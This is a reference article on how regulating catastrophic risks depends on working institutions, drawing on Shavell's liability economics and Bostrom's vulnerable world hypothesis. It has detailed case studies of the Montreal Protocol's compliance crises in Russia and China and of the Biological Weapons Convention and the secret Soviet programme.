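# How far the regulation of catastrophic risks depends on working legal and political institutions

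## How a rule lowers a catastrophic risk, and what it needs from institutions

Regulating catastrophic risks means using binding law to make global disasters less likely. Governments have written such rules for nuclear weapons and reactors, biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases, and more recently for gene synthesis and frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. Some of these rules are treaties between states, and others are domestic statutes, licences or permits. All of them depend on institutions to carry them out. A legislature has to pass the statute, an agency has to employ staff who understand the hazard, and a court has to be willing to rule against a powerful defendant. The parties to a treaty also need verification, a way to check whether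 the others are complying. Where these institutions are weak, even a well-drafted rule may do little to reduce the danger.

It is unclear how much of the trouble with such rules comes from the institutions behind them. New bodies or new rules may be enough, but if the failures stem from deeper faults in political institutions, such as built-in incentives to think short term, reformers may have to confront those faults. Few researchers have put the question to the people who do the work. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people whose jobs covered the governance of AI or biotechnology, including civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Most doubted that existing arrangements would cope, and several thought that governments improve them only after a disaster. In early 2020, a UN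 policy lead on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The interviews, which the researchers arranged through contacts and referrals, are evidence of what insiders believe but cannot settle whether they are right.

### The main terms

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills people or causes ruin on a global scale. Writers set different thresholds. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines "civilizational devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer than a decade. A death toll of 15% would be more than double the combined share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. An existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently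 destroys its prospects.

Direct regulation means a binding rule aimed at the dangerous activity itself. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, gives the example of a state that requires factories to install smoke arrestors. Institutional reform instead changes the institutions that make and apply rules, such as by giving an inspectorate its own source of money or making judges harder to dismiss.

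State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions through staff, money, skill and control of its territory. The rule of law means that known rules, which courts apply, bind public officials and private parties alike. A country can have much of one and little of the other. A capable state without the rule of law can quickly close a dangerous laboratory, but it can just as easily exempt one that belongs to its own army. A state with honest courts but no inspectors may never learn that a dangerous laboratory exists.

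### From enactment to lower risk

Passing a rule changes nothing physical. For the danger to fall, the rule has to cover the activity that produces it, the people engaged in that activity have to obey, and what they then do has to work. A simple product captures this:

risk reduction = coverage × compliance × effectiveness

Suppose a government requires laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to filter the air they release. Coverage is the share of the total danger that comes from laboratories subject to the law, say 0.9, because the statute exempts a few military sites. Compliance is the share of covered laboratories that install and maintain the filters, say 0.8. Effectiveness is the fraction of escapes that a working filter prevents, say 0.7. The rule then removes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the danger, even though all three figures are fairly high.

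If the inspectorate then loses its budget and compliance drops to 0.3, the reduction falls to 19%, even though the statute and the filters have not changed. Better filters could not make up the loss, since even a perfect one would raise the figure only to 27%. These numbers are invented, and the three factors are not really independent, because a stricter rule usually costs more to obey and some of those who would have followed a mild rule will evade a harsh one.

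Compliance is behaviour that meets a rule, whether or not the rule caused it. If most laboratories would have fitted filters anyway to protect their own staff, high compliance is weak evidence of what the law achieved. Statistical studies of treaties have to overcome this difficulty.

A more serious limitation of the product is that it treats every violator as average. One actor can cause a global catastrophe however careful the others are, whereas ten clean factories can partly offset the pollution from a dirty one. If twenty actors (states, companies or laboratories) each have an independent 0.5% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 9.5% in a given year (1 − 0.995^20) and about 63% over ten years. If a rule then leads eighteen of them to cut their yearly chance tenfold, to 0.05%, while two ignore it, the combined risk drops to 1.9% a year.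 The two holdouts account for over half of that remaining risk, which would have been about 1% a year if they had also complied.

This example is still favorable to the rule, because it assumes the holdouts start with the same risk as everyone else. In practice, those who refuse a safety rule may well be the ones who were most careless to begin with, or who want the dangerous capability for its own sake. If the two holdouts each carry a 2% yearly risk, compliance by the other nine-tenths of actors lowers the combined chance only from 12.2% to 4.8%, a drop of about three-fifths. The holdouts account for more than four-fifths of the risk that remains.

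Bostrom notes in a footnote that when many actors can each take some step on their own, the chance that at least one of them takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. He also estimates that halving the pool of people who would deliberately cause destruction would lower the risk by only perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or many thousands to do the worst that a future technology allows, so he suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the pool shrinks it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range three orders wide and 5% of a range six orders wide.

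### Seven preconditions

What a rule needs from institutions can be set out under seven headings.

- Authority: some legislature, agency or treaty body must hold the legal power to bind the people who carry on the dangerous activity.
- Information: the regulator must be able to learn where the activity takes place, how dangerous it is and who is breaking the rule.
- Capacity: the regulator must have the staff, money and technical skill to act on what it learns.
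- Independence: the officials who apply the rule must be free to decide against the industry or ministry that they oversee.
- Enforcement: violators must expect a penalty, or a physical stop to their work, that is heavy enough to change what they do.
- Durability: the rule and the bodies behind it must outlast changes of government, budget and public mood for as long as the danger lasts.
- Reach: the rule must extend to every place from which the harm could come, including other countries.

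The list is this reference's arrangement of ideas from the work on state capacity and regulation, and another writer might divide the subject differently. Two other terms relate to items on the list. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry or ministry it is supposed to check, is a failure of independence. Preemption, in which federal law overrides US state law, concerns authority because it determines which of the two governments may regulate a company.

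Authority and reach mostly determine coverage. Compliance depends on enforcement, which requires information, staff and independence. Information also affects effectiveness, since a regulator that misunderstands the hazard may require the wrong precaution. Studies of particular officials identify similar factors. According to Nathan and Hyams's summary, Simonet and Leseur found that French local authorities faced five main barriers to adapting to climate change: resources, the skills of officials, awareness within the authority, the priority that climate received, and regulatory requirements.

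Each of the seven can be present in part, and one can sometimes stand in for another. Detecting a violation takes fewer inspectors if a satellite can photograph it than if it takes place in a basement. Rules also differ in how much they need the seven. If obeying a rule costs little and brings commercial advantage, weak enforcement may do no harm.

### Why liability cannot take the place of prevention

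Liability can also make dangerous activities safer, by making those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. At first sight it demands much less of the state than preventive regulation, which sets duties before any harm occurs. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whether or not it was careless, so a court needs to establish only who caused the harm and how large it was. The company, which knows its own business best, works out which precautions are worth taking. Shavell adds that the state and the parties bear the cost of a liability system only when harm has happened, which is a real saving when accidents are rare. These are considerable attractions for a government short of engineers and inspectors.

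Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each method costs to run. Differences in knowledge usually favour liability. Inability to pay and escape from suit favour regulation, and both problems are extreme for catastrophic harms.

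In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he put the comparison into mathematics. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when the firm chooses the *x* that minimises

x + p(x)·h

that is, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Now let *y* be the firm's assets and *q* the probability that somebody sues it successfully. The firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so a firm that faces only liability will minimise

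x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The two expressions agree only when suit is certain and the assets cover the harm. Otherwise the firm takes too little care. Once *h* exceeds *y*, moreover, further increases in the possible harm have no effect on its behaviour, so that a firm with $10bn takes the same care whether it might destroy $20bn or the whole economy.

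Suppose a firm with $10bn in assets runs a 1% chance of causing $1tn in harm, and can buy a precaution that halves the chance to 0.5%. The precaution is worth 0.5% of $1tn, or $5bn, to society. It is worth only 0.5% of $10bn, or $50m, to the firm, which can lose no more than its assets. If the precaution costs $1bn, the firm has good financial reason to refuse it, even though society would gain five times the price. The firm could make this choice without malice and knowing the odds exactly. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell remarks that harm often exceeds a party's assets "even if the party is a large firm".

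A low probability of suit, *q*, further weakens the firm's incentive to take precautions. Shavell had in mind harms that are hard to trace or that fall thinly on many people, as with some pollution. The worst catastrophes would also lower *q*, because they may leave no functioning court to hear a claim and no claimant to bring it. If *q* is zero, the firm gains nothing from the precaution. The usual correction for injurers who sometimes escape liability is to raise damages in proportion, so that a firm with a one-in-two chance of escape pays double when it is caught. This does not help when the firm cannot pay even the original damages.

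Several remedies for the judgment-proof problem leave the firm's decision in private hands, and Shavell reviews them. None copes well with a trillion-dollar loss.

- A minimum-assets requirement would exclude nearly every firm from the activity, including those whose work is worth the risk.
- Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive if insurers observe the precautions and price them, but an insurer that cannot pay $1tn either is judgment-proof in its turn.
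- Liability for a second party, such as a parent company or a lender, brings in more assets, though seldom a hundred times more.
- A tax equal to the expected harm works better on paper: it would be $10bn in the example without the precaution and $5bn with it, so the firm would see the full social value of care.

However, the tax requires the government to know beforehand whether the chance of an event is 1% or 0.1%, even though the event may never have happened. The tax therefore loses liability's advantage in information.

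Criminal penalties can apply to a manager even when the company has no assets left to lose, but they also require a court after the event if the offence is causing the harm. A law that makes it an offence to break a safety duty is a form of preventive regulation.

In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard suited to the average, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the riskier ones. Using regulation and liability together is therefore generally best, because the state sets a minimum standard and the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But when firms' assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, liability no longer pushes any firm above the minimum, and regulation alone does as well as both together. For a technology that could cause harms of every size, liability can still help prevent the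 accidents that a company could survive and pay for. Preventing catastrophic ones is left to rules that apply beforehand, and those depend on a regulator that understands the danger well enough to set the standard and can make firms meet it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Shavell assumes that the state can make firms meet its standard. Bostrom considers technologies for which no present state or treaty could enforce one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and humanity has never drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than wise policy, and notes that inventors cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

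His main illustration starts from the fact that an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He then supposes that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that learned of this early might try to close the physics departments, but dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. It might then try to confiscate glass and batteries. Both measures are direct regulation, and both fail on coverage and compliance, because the materials are in every home and a handful of violators is enough to cause a catastrophe.

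The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, and cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
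2. The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to solve problems of coordination between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse: many actors follow their own interest, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities by how the destruction would come about, and the remedy differs with the type.

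A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the apocalyptic residual will cause it, as with the glass-and-metal bomb. Bostrom thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Deterrence fails against them because they do not mind being caught. Preventive policing would stop them by watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. Bostrom sketches an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software scans the recordings for suspicious acts. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

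In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors with strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed the other's nuclear forces by striking first. Each side would then have had reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to. Domestic policing helps little because the states that control the police are themselves the danger, and Bostrom allows that stronger domestic control might even make wars worse. The remedy is global governance that can forbid the destructive act and verify that everyone complies.

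A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one. Small incentives could be enough, and he guesses that half the world's population might take a harmful action if it saved them even 1% of their income. Global governance is again the main need, because some states will leave the costly work to others. Intensive surveillance is usually unnecessary, since emissions accumulate slowly, the authorities can penalise polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape.

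Type-0 covers accidents that nobody foresaw, where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows how this could happen. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. A similar error in a more dangerous experiment could leave no chance to recover. Neither policing nor global governance directly addresses this type of risk. More caution and better risk assessment could, provided that less careful actors would not soon run the same experiment anyway.

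If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would need effective preventive policing, and some form of global governance would also have to compel states that refused to provide it.

Part of this argument is true by definition. Bostrom defines a vulnerable world as one that is safe only outside the semi-anarchic condition, so such a world must leave that condition to be safe. The substantive claim is that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom leaves this open, saying only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He also grants that institutions strong enough for the task would themselves be dangerous. He argues for building them early because a reliable system of surveillance or international control would take years to set up, while a published discovery might leave only days or hours to respond.

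For the near term, he recommends narrower measures of ordinary direct regulation, such as background checks for staff in some biological laboratories and supplying synthetic DNA through a few closely monitored providers instead of machines that anyone can buy. He warns that these measures protect against only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time. He also gives a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible real case of Type-2a, since competition could tempt a leading developer to launch a system before it is safe.

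## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to stop making and using the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The layer lies roughly 10 to 50 km above the ground and absorbs most of the sun's high-frequency ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, are stable enough to reach that height intact. Ultraviolet light then frees their chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can react with up to 100,000 ozone molecules. These figures come from the *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009), a review by the Evaluation Office of the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that paid for much of the Russian phase-out. By the mid-1980s, ozone over Antarctica had fallen by as much as 60 to 70% below its pre-1975 level. Further losses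 would have meant more skin cancer, more crop damage and less of the plankton on which marine life depends.

Every country has ratified the Protocol, and Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, notes that many regard it as the most successful environmental treaty. It came under strain twice. In the 1990s Russia could not meet obligations that the Soviet Union had accepted, and in the 2010s factories in eastern China secretly went back to a chemical that countries had supposedly phased out. These episodes are the best evidence of how the treaty depended on institutions and what happened when those institutions fell short.

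### How the treaty works

The Protocol limits each country's production and consumption. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from factory and customs records without tracking individual refrigerators. The limits for each group of chemicals start with a freeze, then fall in percentage steps to zero. Industrialised countries had to give up halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, by January 1994 and CFCs by January 1996. Developing countries had 10 to 15 years longer and gave up CFCs by 2010. The parties can approve exceptions for "essential uses" case by case, and industrialised producers could still produce up to 15% of an earlier baseline to supply the basic needs of developing countries.

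The parties can tighten these limits in two ways. An amendment adds new chemicals and binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment speeds up the schedule for chemicals the treaty already covers and binds the parties automatically after a set period. Adjustments let the parties respond to new science without waiting for national parliaments, but a government can then face a much stricter deadline than the one it agreed to.

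Trade rules discourage countries from staying outside the treaty. Parties may not trade controlled chemicals, or listed products containing them, with non-parties, although a non-party that shows it meets the limits may obtain an exemption. A country that relied on imported CFCs therefore had a strong reason to join, and a country that exported them would lose customers if it left. The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not yet feasible.

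The parties set up the Multilateral Fund for developing countries in 1990, at first on an interim basis and with $240m. Industrialised countries pay into it, and UN agencies and the World Bank use the money to convert factories and train officials.

Each party must report its production and trade every year. The Implementation Committee, made up of representatives of ten parties, considers doubts about a party's compliance. Other parties and the treaty's secretariat can raise a case, and a government can report its own difficulties. The Committee questions the government and makes recommendations to the full Meeting of the Parties, which alone can decide what to do. The Meeting may offer assistance, issue a caution, or suspend rights under the treaty, including the right to trade as a party.

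*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996) examines the Committee's work up to December 1995. By then the Committee had summoned 16 parties that persistently failed to send data. Four did not cooperate, though half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. But the one threat to withdraw funding, against Mauritania, produced results almost at once. Victor also found that the Committee spent nearly all its effort on missing reports and very little on whether the reports it received were accurate, a weakness that mattered two decades later in China.

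### Russia and the obligations of a vanished state

The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in November 1988 on the same terms as other industrialised countries. It dissolved in December 1991, and within a month the new Russian Federation ratified the amendments of 1990, which committed it to further cuts and to paying into the Multilateral Fund. In 1992 the parties agreed a faster timetable, with 1 January 1996 as the end date for CFCs. Russia did not ratify that year's amendments, but the new date was an adjustment, which bound it without ratification. The Russian government was struggling to keep control of its nuclear weapons, and it had little more than three years to rebuild several industries that used the restricted chemicals.

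In May 1995 Russia, together with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, warned the other parties that it might miss the phase-out deadline. Russia wanted up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports. At the Meeting of the Parties in Vienna that December, its minister pointed out that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol. He also called the Soviet collapse a case of *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from carrying out a treaty. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, doubts that Russia expected to win with these arguments. Russia had ratified the 1990 amendments in its own name, and legal opinion on such excuses varied too widely to settle the matter. He concludes that Russia used the arguments to gain sympathy, since it never disowned the treaty's aims and could have withdrawn.

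Russia did not get its extension. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* records that the parties noted Russia's compliance in 1995 but expected it to be in breach in 1996. They allowed it to go on exporting ozone-depleting chemicals to other industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, provided that it prevented resale elsewhere. They also recommended international aid, to be paid only if any questions about Russia's reports or actions were settled with the Implementation Committee.

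Russia objected and demanded a vote. The decision passed without a vote because the secretariat ruled that a single objection did not prevent consensus. Werksman thinks this "consensus minus one" may matter more than the decision itself, since a country in breach could otherwise have blocked any measure against it. The trade restriction was unclear. The text permits some exports without expressly forbidding others, and does not mention sales to developing countries, though Russia later said it was restricting those too.

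The aid came from the GEF, because Russia did not count as a developing country and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. In 1996 the GEF approved $60m, in three instalments, to convert factories that used the chemicals. A separate scheme was to compensate the seven enterprises that made them for closing their production facilities. Donors put up $19m, and the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) proposed adding $8.5m of GEF money. The enterprises would receive 30% of their compensation once all of them had signed agreements, and the other 70% only after independent experts had verified that the facilities had closed for good. The Russian government also had to bring a ban on production into force before the grant took effect.

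### How much of the Russian decline was policy

According to the World Bank, Russian production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 tonnes in 1998. Russia reported a slightly lower figure for 1990, about 110,000 tonnes. The Bank's document later gives 12,070 tonnes as an earlier forecast of 1998 *consumption*, so one of the two uses may be a mistake. Actual consumption that year was 7,165 tonnes, but Russia also produced for export, so output of around 12,000 tonnes is plausible. The scale of the decline is not in doubt.

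Most of the fall in Russian production came before there was much policy that could have caused it. Production was already down to 66,500 tonnes in 1992. The World Bank put the cost of the closure scheme at $27.5m, or $0.63 per kilogram of 1995 output, which implies output of about 44,000 tonnes that year. If that is right, about 70% of the fall from 1990 to 1998 had happened by 1995. Production quotas and GEF funding both began in 1996. The share is approximate because the Bank's cost figure weights each chemical by how strongly it attacks ozone. But Russia admitted in Vienna that the slump in industry, rather than its laws, had kept it within the limits until then.

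Consumption fits the same pattern. It fell from 70,000 tonnes in 1990 to under 10,000 in 1998, but the GEF's factory conversions had removed only 2,500 tonnes of annual use by the Bank's May 1999 report. Several refrigerator makers on the Bank's lists had cut their use of CFCs because they had stopped or nearly stopped making refrigerators.

The aid may still have helped, because idle plants can restart and Russia still had the nominal capacity to make 143,200 tonnes a year. Yet production did not return when the economy recovered. The GEF Evaluation Office compared Russian consumption of the chemicals with gross domestic product (GDP). From 1990 to 1996 the correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean that the two moved in perfect step. From 1997 to 2000 it was −0.68, meaning that they tended to move in opposite directions. The later figure rests on only four annual observations, and it comes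 from the evaluation office of the fund that paid for the work. Stronger evidence is that CFC production ended in 2000, just as the economy was growing again, except for small amounts for medical aerosols and the aerospace industry.

The institutions did not last as well as the factory closures. In 2004, when the money ended, Russia abolished the unit that had run the programme. By 2009 nobody was collecting data systematically, most customs officers lacked training on the chemicals and equipment to detect them, and businesses told the evaluators that CFCs were easy to buy. Labels on some of the CFCs suggested they came from China. Paying to dismantle a factory had an effect that did not depend on the Russian state staying effective, whereas controlling imports required officials to keep working year after year.

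### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 was commonly used to blow insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so its concentration in the atmosphere should have declined at a steady and predictable rate. Scientists know roughly how fast the gas breaks down, so they can calculate emissions from the concentrations that monitoring stations measure. In May 2018 researchers from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and European universities reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half. Annual emissions since 2013 had been 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes higher than before. The likely cause was new production, probably in East Asia.

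The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then bought chemical samples online from Chinese suppliers and had them tested. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in the foam industry were involved in selling or using CFC-11. According to the agency, demand for good insulation rose after China tightened fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012. In 2013, as the Protocol required, China began to phase out HCFC-141b, the chemical that had replaced CFC-11 in foam. The price of HCFC-141b rose, which helped make it profitable to break the Protocol, and some manufacturers quietly returned to the more harmful CFC-11.

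In 2019 scientists located the source more precisely with frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of eastern China. When a reading jumped, they used a model of the winds to trace where the polluted air had been over the previous days. They then estimated which pattern of emissions best fitted many such readings. Yang puts China's share of the unexpected emissions at over half. Later estimates for eastern China imply that emissions rose from 7.2 gigagrams a year in 2008–2012 to about 15 in 2014–2017. That rise of nearly 8 is about three-fifths of the global increase, although the margins of error also allow a share below half. Nobody has established where the rest came from. The two stations cover only the part of China where about 35% of its people live, and few stations cover Africa, South America or the rest of Asia.

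Chinese regulators had concentrated on the roughly 50 licensed companies that made ozone-depleting chemicals, giving them quotas and inspecting them often. The foam industry had many small and medium-sized firms, which would have cost far more to police. The illegal CFC-11 also reached these firms already mixed into a liquid called "white agent", so inspectors would have had to test the liquid to find it. Nobody expected CFC-11 to return after it had officially been phased out, and local officials had no procedure for finding it, no portable detectors and no suitable penalties.

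The Chinese delegation at first called the campaigners' report baseless but accepted the *Nature* study. Between August and October 2018 the environment ministry nonetheless inspected 1,172 companies. It found CFC-11 in products from ten of them and discovered two illegal production sites, which held a total of 29.9 tonnes. At the parties' meeting that November, China admitted that its monitoring of these chemicals was "extremely weak". The ministry ran a second inspection campaign in the summer of 2019. It also gave inspectors portable detectors, offered rewards to informants, told six agencies to develop the capacity to test industrial products, and began to monitor carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFCs. New regulations in 2024 raised the penalties substantially.

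CFC-11 emissions from eastern China fell to 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams in 2019, 10 ± 3 below the 2014–2017 level and back within the range that preceded the violations. Inspections cannot fully explain the drop. Officials found only 29.9 tonnes in 2018, less than 0.5% of one year's excess emissions, so most of the illegal producers had either shut down before anyone reached them or escaped notice. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and the related chemical CFC-12 declined one or two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was falling during 2017 and 2018. Part of that decline may have come before the *Nature* study and the national campaign. Publicity and the fear of prosecution could account for much of the rest, but the evidence does not separate their effects from those of other causes.

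Some of the damage is still to come, because foam releases its gas slowly and products in eastern China may contain up to 112 gigagrams more CFC-11 than they did before 2013. That is over twenty years of emissions at the 2019 rate. Even so, scientists think the world has avoided any substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

### What remains unmonitored

Scientists and campaigners, not the Protocol's own bodies, discovered the violation. The parties have since tried to make detection depend less on luck. They asked their scientific panel to identify gaps in the monitoring network, and in late 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations. That sum does not cover years of measurements, so much of Asia, Africa and South America probably still lacked adequate coverage in 2025 and 2026. Work on stronger licensing of controlled substances was also unfinished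 at the end of 2024.

China's own monitoring network has similar gaps on a smaller scale. Yang says the government is still laying the groundwork for nationwide air monitoring for ozone-depleting chemicals, and warns that illegal production can move to places with fewer instruments. Since 2022, researchers have also found unexpected emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making refrigerants, and suspicion has again turned to China. In 2024, the United States proposed a decision on these emissions, China responded with its own draft, and the parties had to negotiate a compromise.

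### Help or punishment

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. In their view, states usually fall short because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to comply, or because large economic changes take time, so other parties should mostly help them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom responded in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance often means only that a treaty requires little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that states can gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, which therefore need stronger punishments.

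Russia's record up to 1995 supports their warning about compliance figures. Russia met the limits on production and consumption, but the economic slump had made them easy to meet. It did worse on its other duties. As Werksman reports, the Implementation Committee found in 1995 that Russia had not met its reporting obligations, and by April 1996 Russia owed the Multilateral Fund over $54m. It also breached the limits once they began to require real changes. It then moved towards compliance mainly because it received help, as Chayes and Chayes would have advised. Without aid, Russia could cut output, import expensive substitutes or violate the treaty, and aid allowed it to afford another option.

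However, the help came with conditions, which gave the donors leverage. Withholding a promised payment is a mild punishment, since it leaves a government no worse off than if nobody had offered the money. It worked on Russia and Mauritania because both wanted the funds. The limits on Russia's exports were closer to the penalties that Downs and his colleagues had in mind, but the limits were worded so loosely that their effect is hard to judge.

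China fits less well with the view that states fail to comply mainly because they lack capacity. It was the largest recipient of money from the Multilateral Fund, and it could inspect over a thousand companies within about three months when it chose to. It did lack detectors and test methods, which Chayes and Chayes would count as a lack of capacity, but it acquired them quickly once the problem became public. The foam makers had broken the rules to save money, and stopping them took inspections and prosecutions. The other parties imposed no formal penalty on China. They may not have needed to, because Japan had remarked at the 2018 meeting that it might be hard to keep supporting the Fund at its current level if production continued in the countries that received its money.

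The episodes support helping governments that want to comply, on conditions that others can check, and deterring the firms they regulate. They leave the hardest part of the argument untested, because neither the Russian nor the Chinese government had decided as national policy to keep making the chemicals. Victor also noticed a difficulty with the advice to match deep commitments with strong penalties. Some governments were reluctant to accept a more powerful procedure because they were unsure that they could meet the Protocol's strict limits.

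### Why the case was comparatively easy

The ozone treaty had advantages that many other rules lack. Relatively few chemical plants made the controlled substances (seven enterprises in Russia and about 50 in China), so governments could cut off the supply without monitoring every user. Substitutes existed for most purposes. Arnest, a large Russian aerosol company, switched from CFCs to hydrocarbon propellants for $15.8m, of which the GEF paid $5.65m.

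Industry also had reasons to cooperate. Chemical companies in rich countries could sell the replacements, and producers in poorer countries received money to convert and kept their access to export markets. The GEF Evaluation Office surveyed 71 firms that had received aid in Russia and other former communist countries, and found that 54 were still in business in 2009. Some had gained customers after converting. This helps to explain why so few firms resisted, though it doesn't prove that conversion was profitable, since the funders had chosen firms that looked financially sound.

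The parties also had time to notice cheating, argue about it and respond, because the harm builds up slowly. The gases spread through the air, where a station in another country can measure them. Several years of large-scale cheating did not undo the work of everyone who complied, whereas a single laboratory or missile crew might cause a catastrophe in a day.

The Chinese violations arose where two of these advantages had weakened. Foam makers were numerous and small, and the legal substitute was becoming more expensive.

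## The ban on biological weapons and the Soviet programme that broke it

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 member countries. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. Throughout its membership, it secretly ran a biological weapons programme larger than any other. When the convention took effect in March 1975, it had no equivalent of the ozone treaty's annual reports, its compliance committee or the gases that foreign stations could measure.

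### What the treaty forbids and what it lacks

Article I, as reproduced by NTI (1972), forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment for delivering them. There is no list of banned organisms, so whether a laboratory is legal depends on what its work is for. Protective work, such as making vaccines, is allowed.

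Under Article IV, each party must take whatever measures are needed to prevent banned activities on its territory. According to a United Nations conference paper, these should include criminal penalties, rules that apply to a country's citizens abroad if its constitution permits, and security for dangerous organisms in laboratories. Such laws can restrain a company or a terrorist, but they do little against a government that has decided to make the weapons, since that government appoints the police and prosecutors.

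Britain's original draft of the convention would have banned research and provided for on-site inspection. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, his written testimony to the US Congress. Other treaties of the period did include ways to check compliance, as Tuzmukhamedov (2021) notes in an introduction to the convention for the UN's online library of international law. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty relied on an international inspection agency, and the United States and the Soviet Union could each monitor the limits on their missiles by satellite. In 1986 the convention's parties agreed to exchange information on their laboratories and biological defence programmes. That agreement is only politically binding, so a government that files a false declaration, or none, breaks no legal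 duty to report.

A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The complaint should include all possible evidence, even though gathering evidence is the purpose of an investigation. The veto is a larger obstacle. Under the UN Charter, any of the Council's five permanent members can block a substantive decision, including one to open an investigation. The Soviet Union held a permanent seat, which Russia inherited. The other two depositaries, Britain and the United States, are also permanent members.

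No party used the complaint procedure for 47 years. Russia became the first in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of violations at laboratories in Ukraine, as Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* recounts. Russia proposed a Security Council resolution to set up an investigative committee, but the resolution failed in a vote.

### A weapons programme under civilian cover

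In August 1971 the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical drafts of the treaty. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of that year. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, because the relevant documents are still secret. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972 but kept building up the programme, which violated the treaty from 1975, when it took effect.

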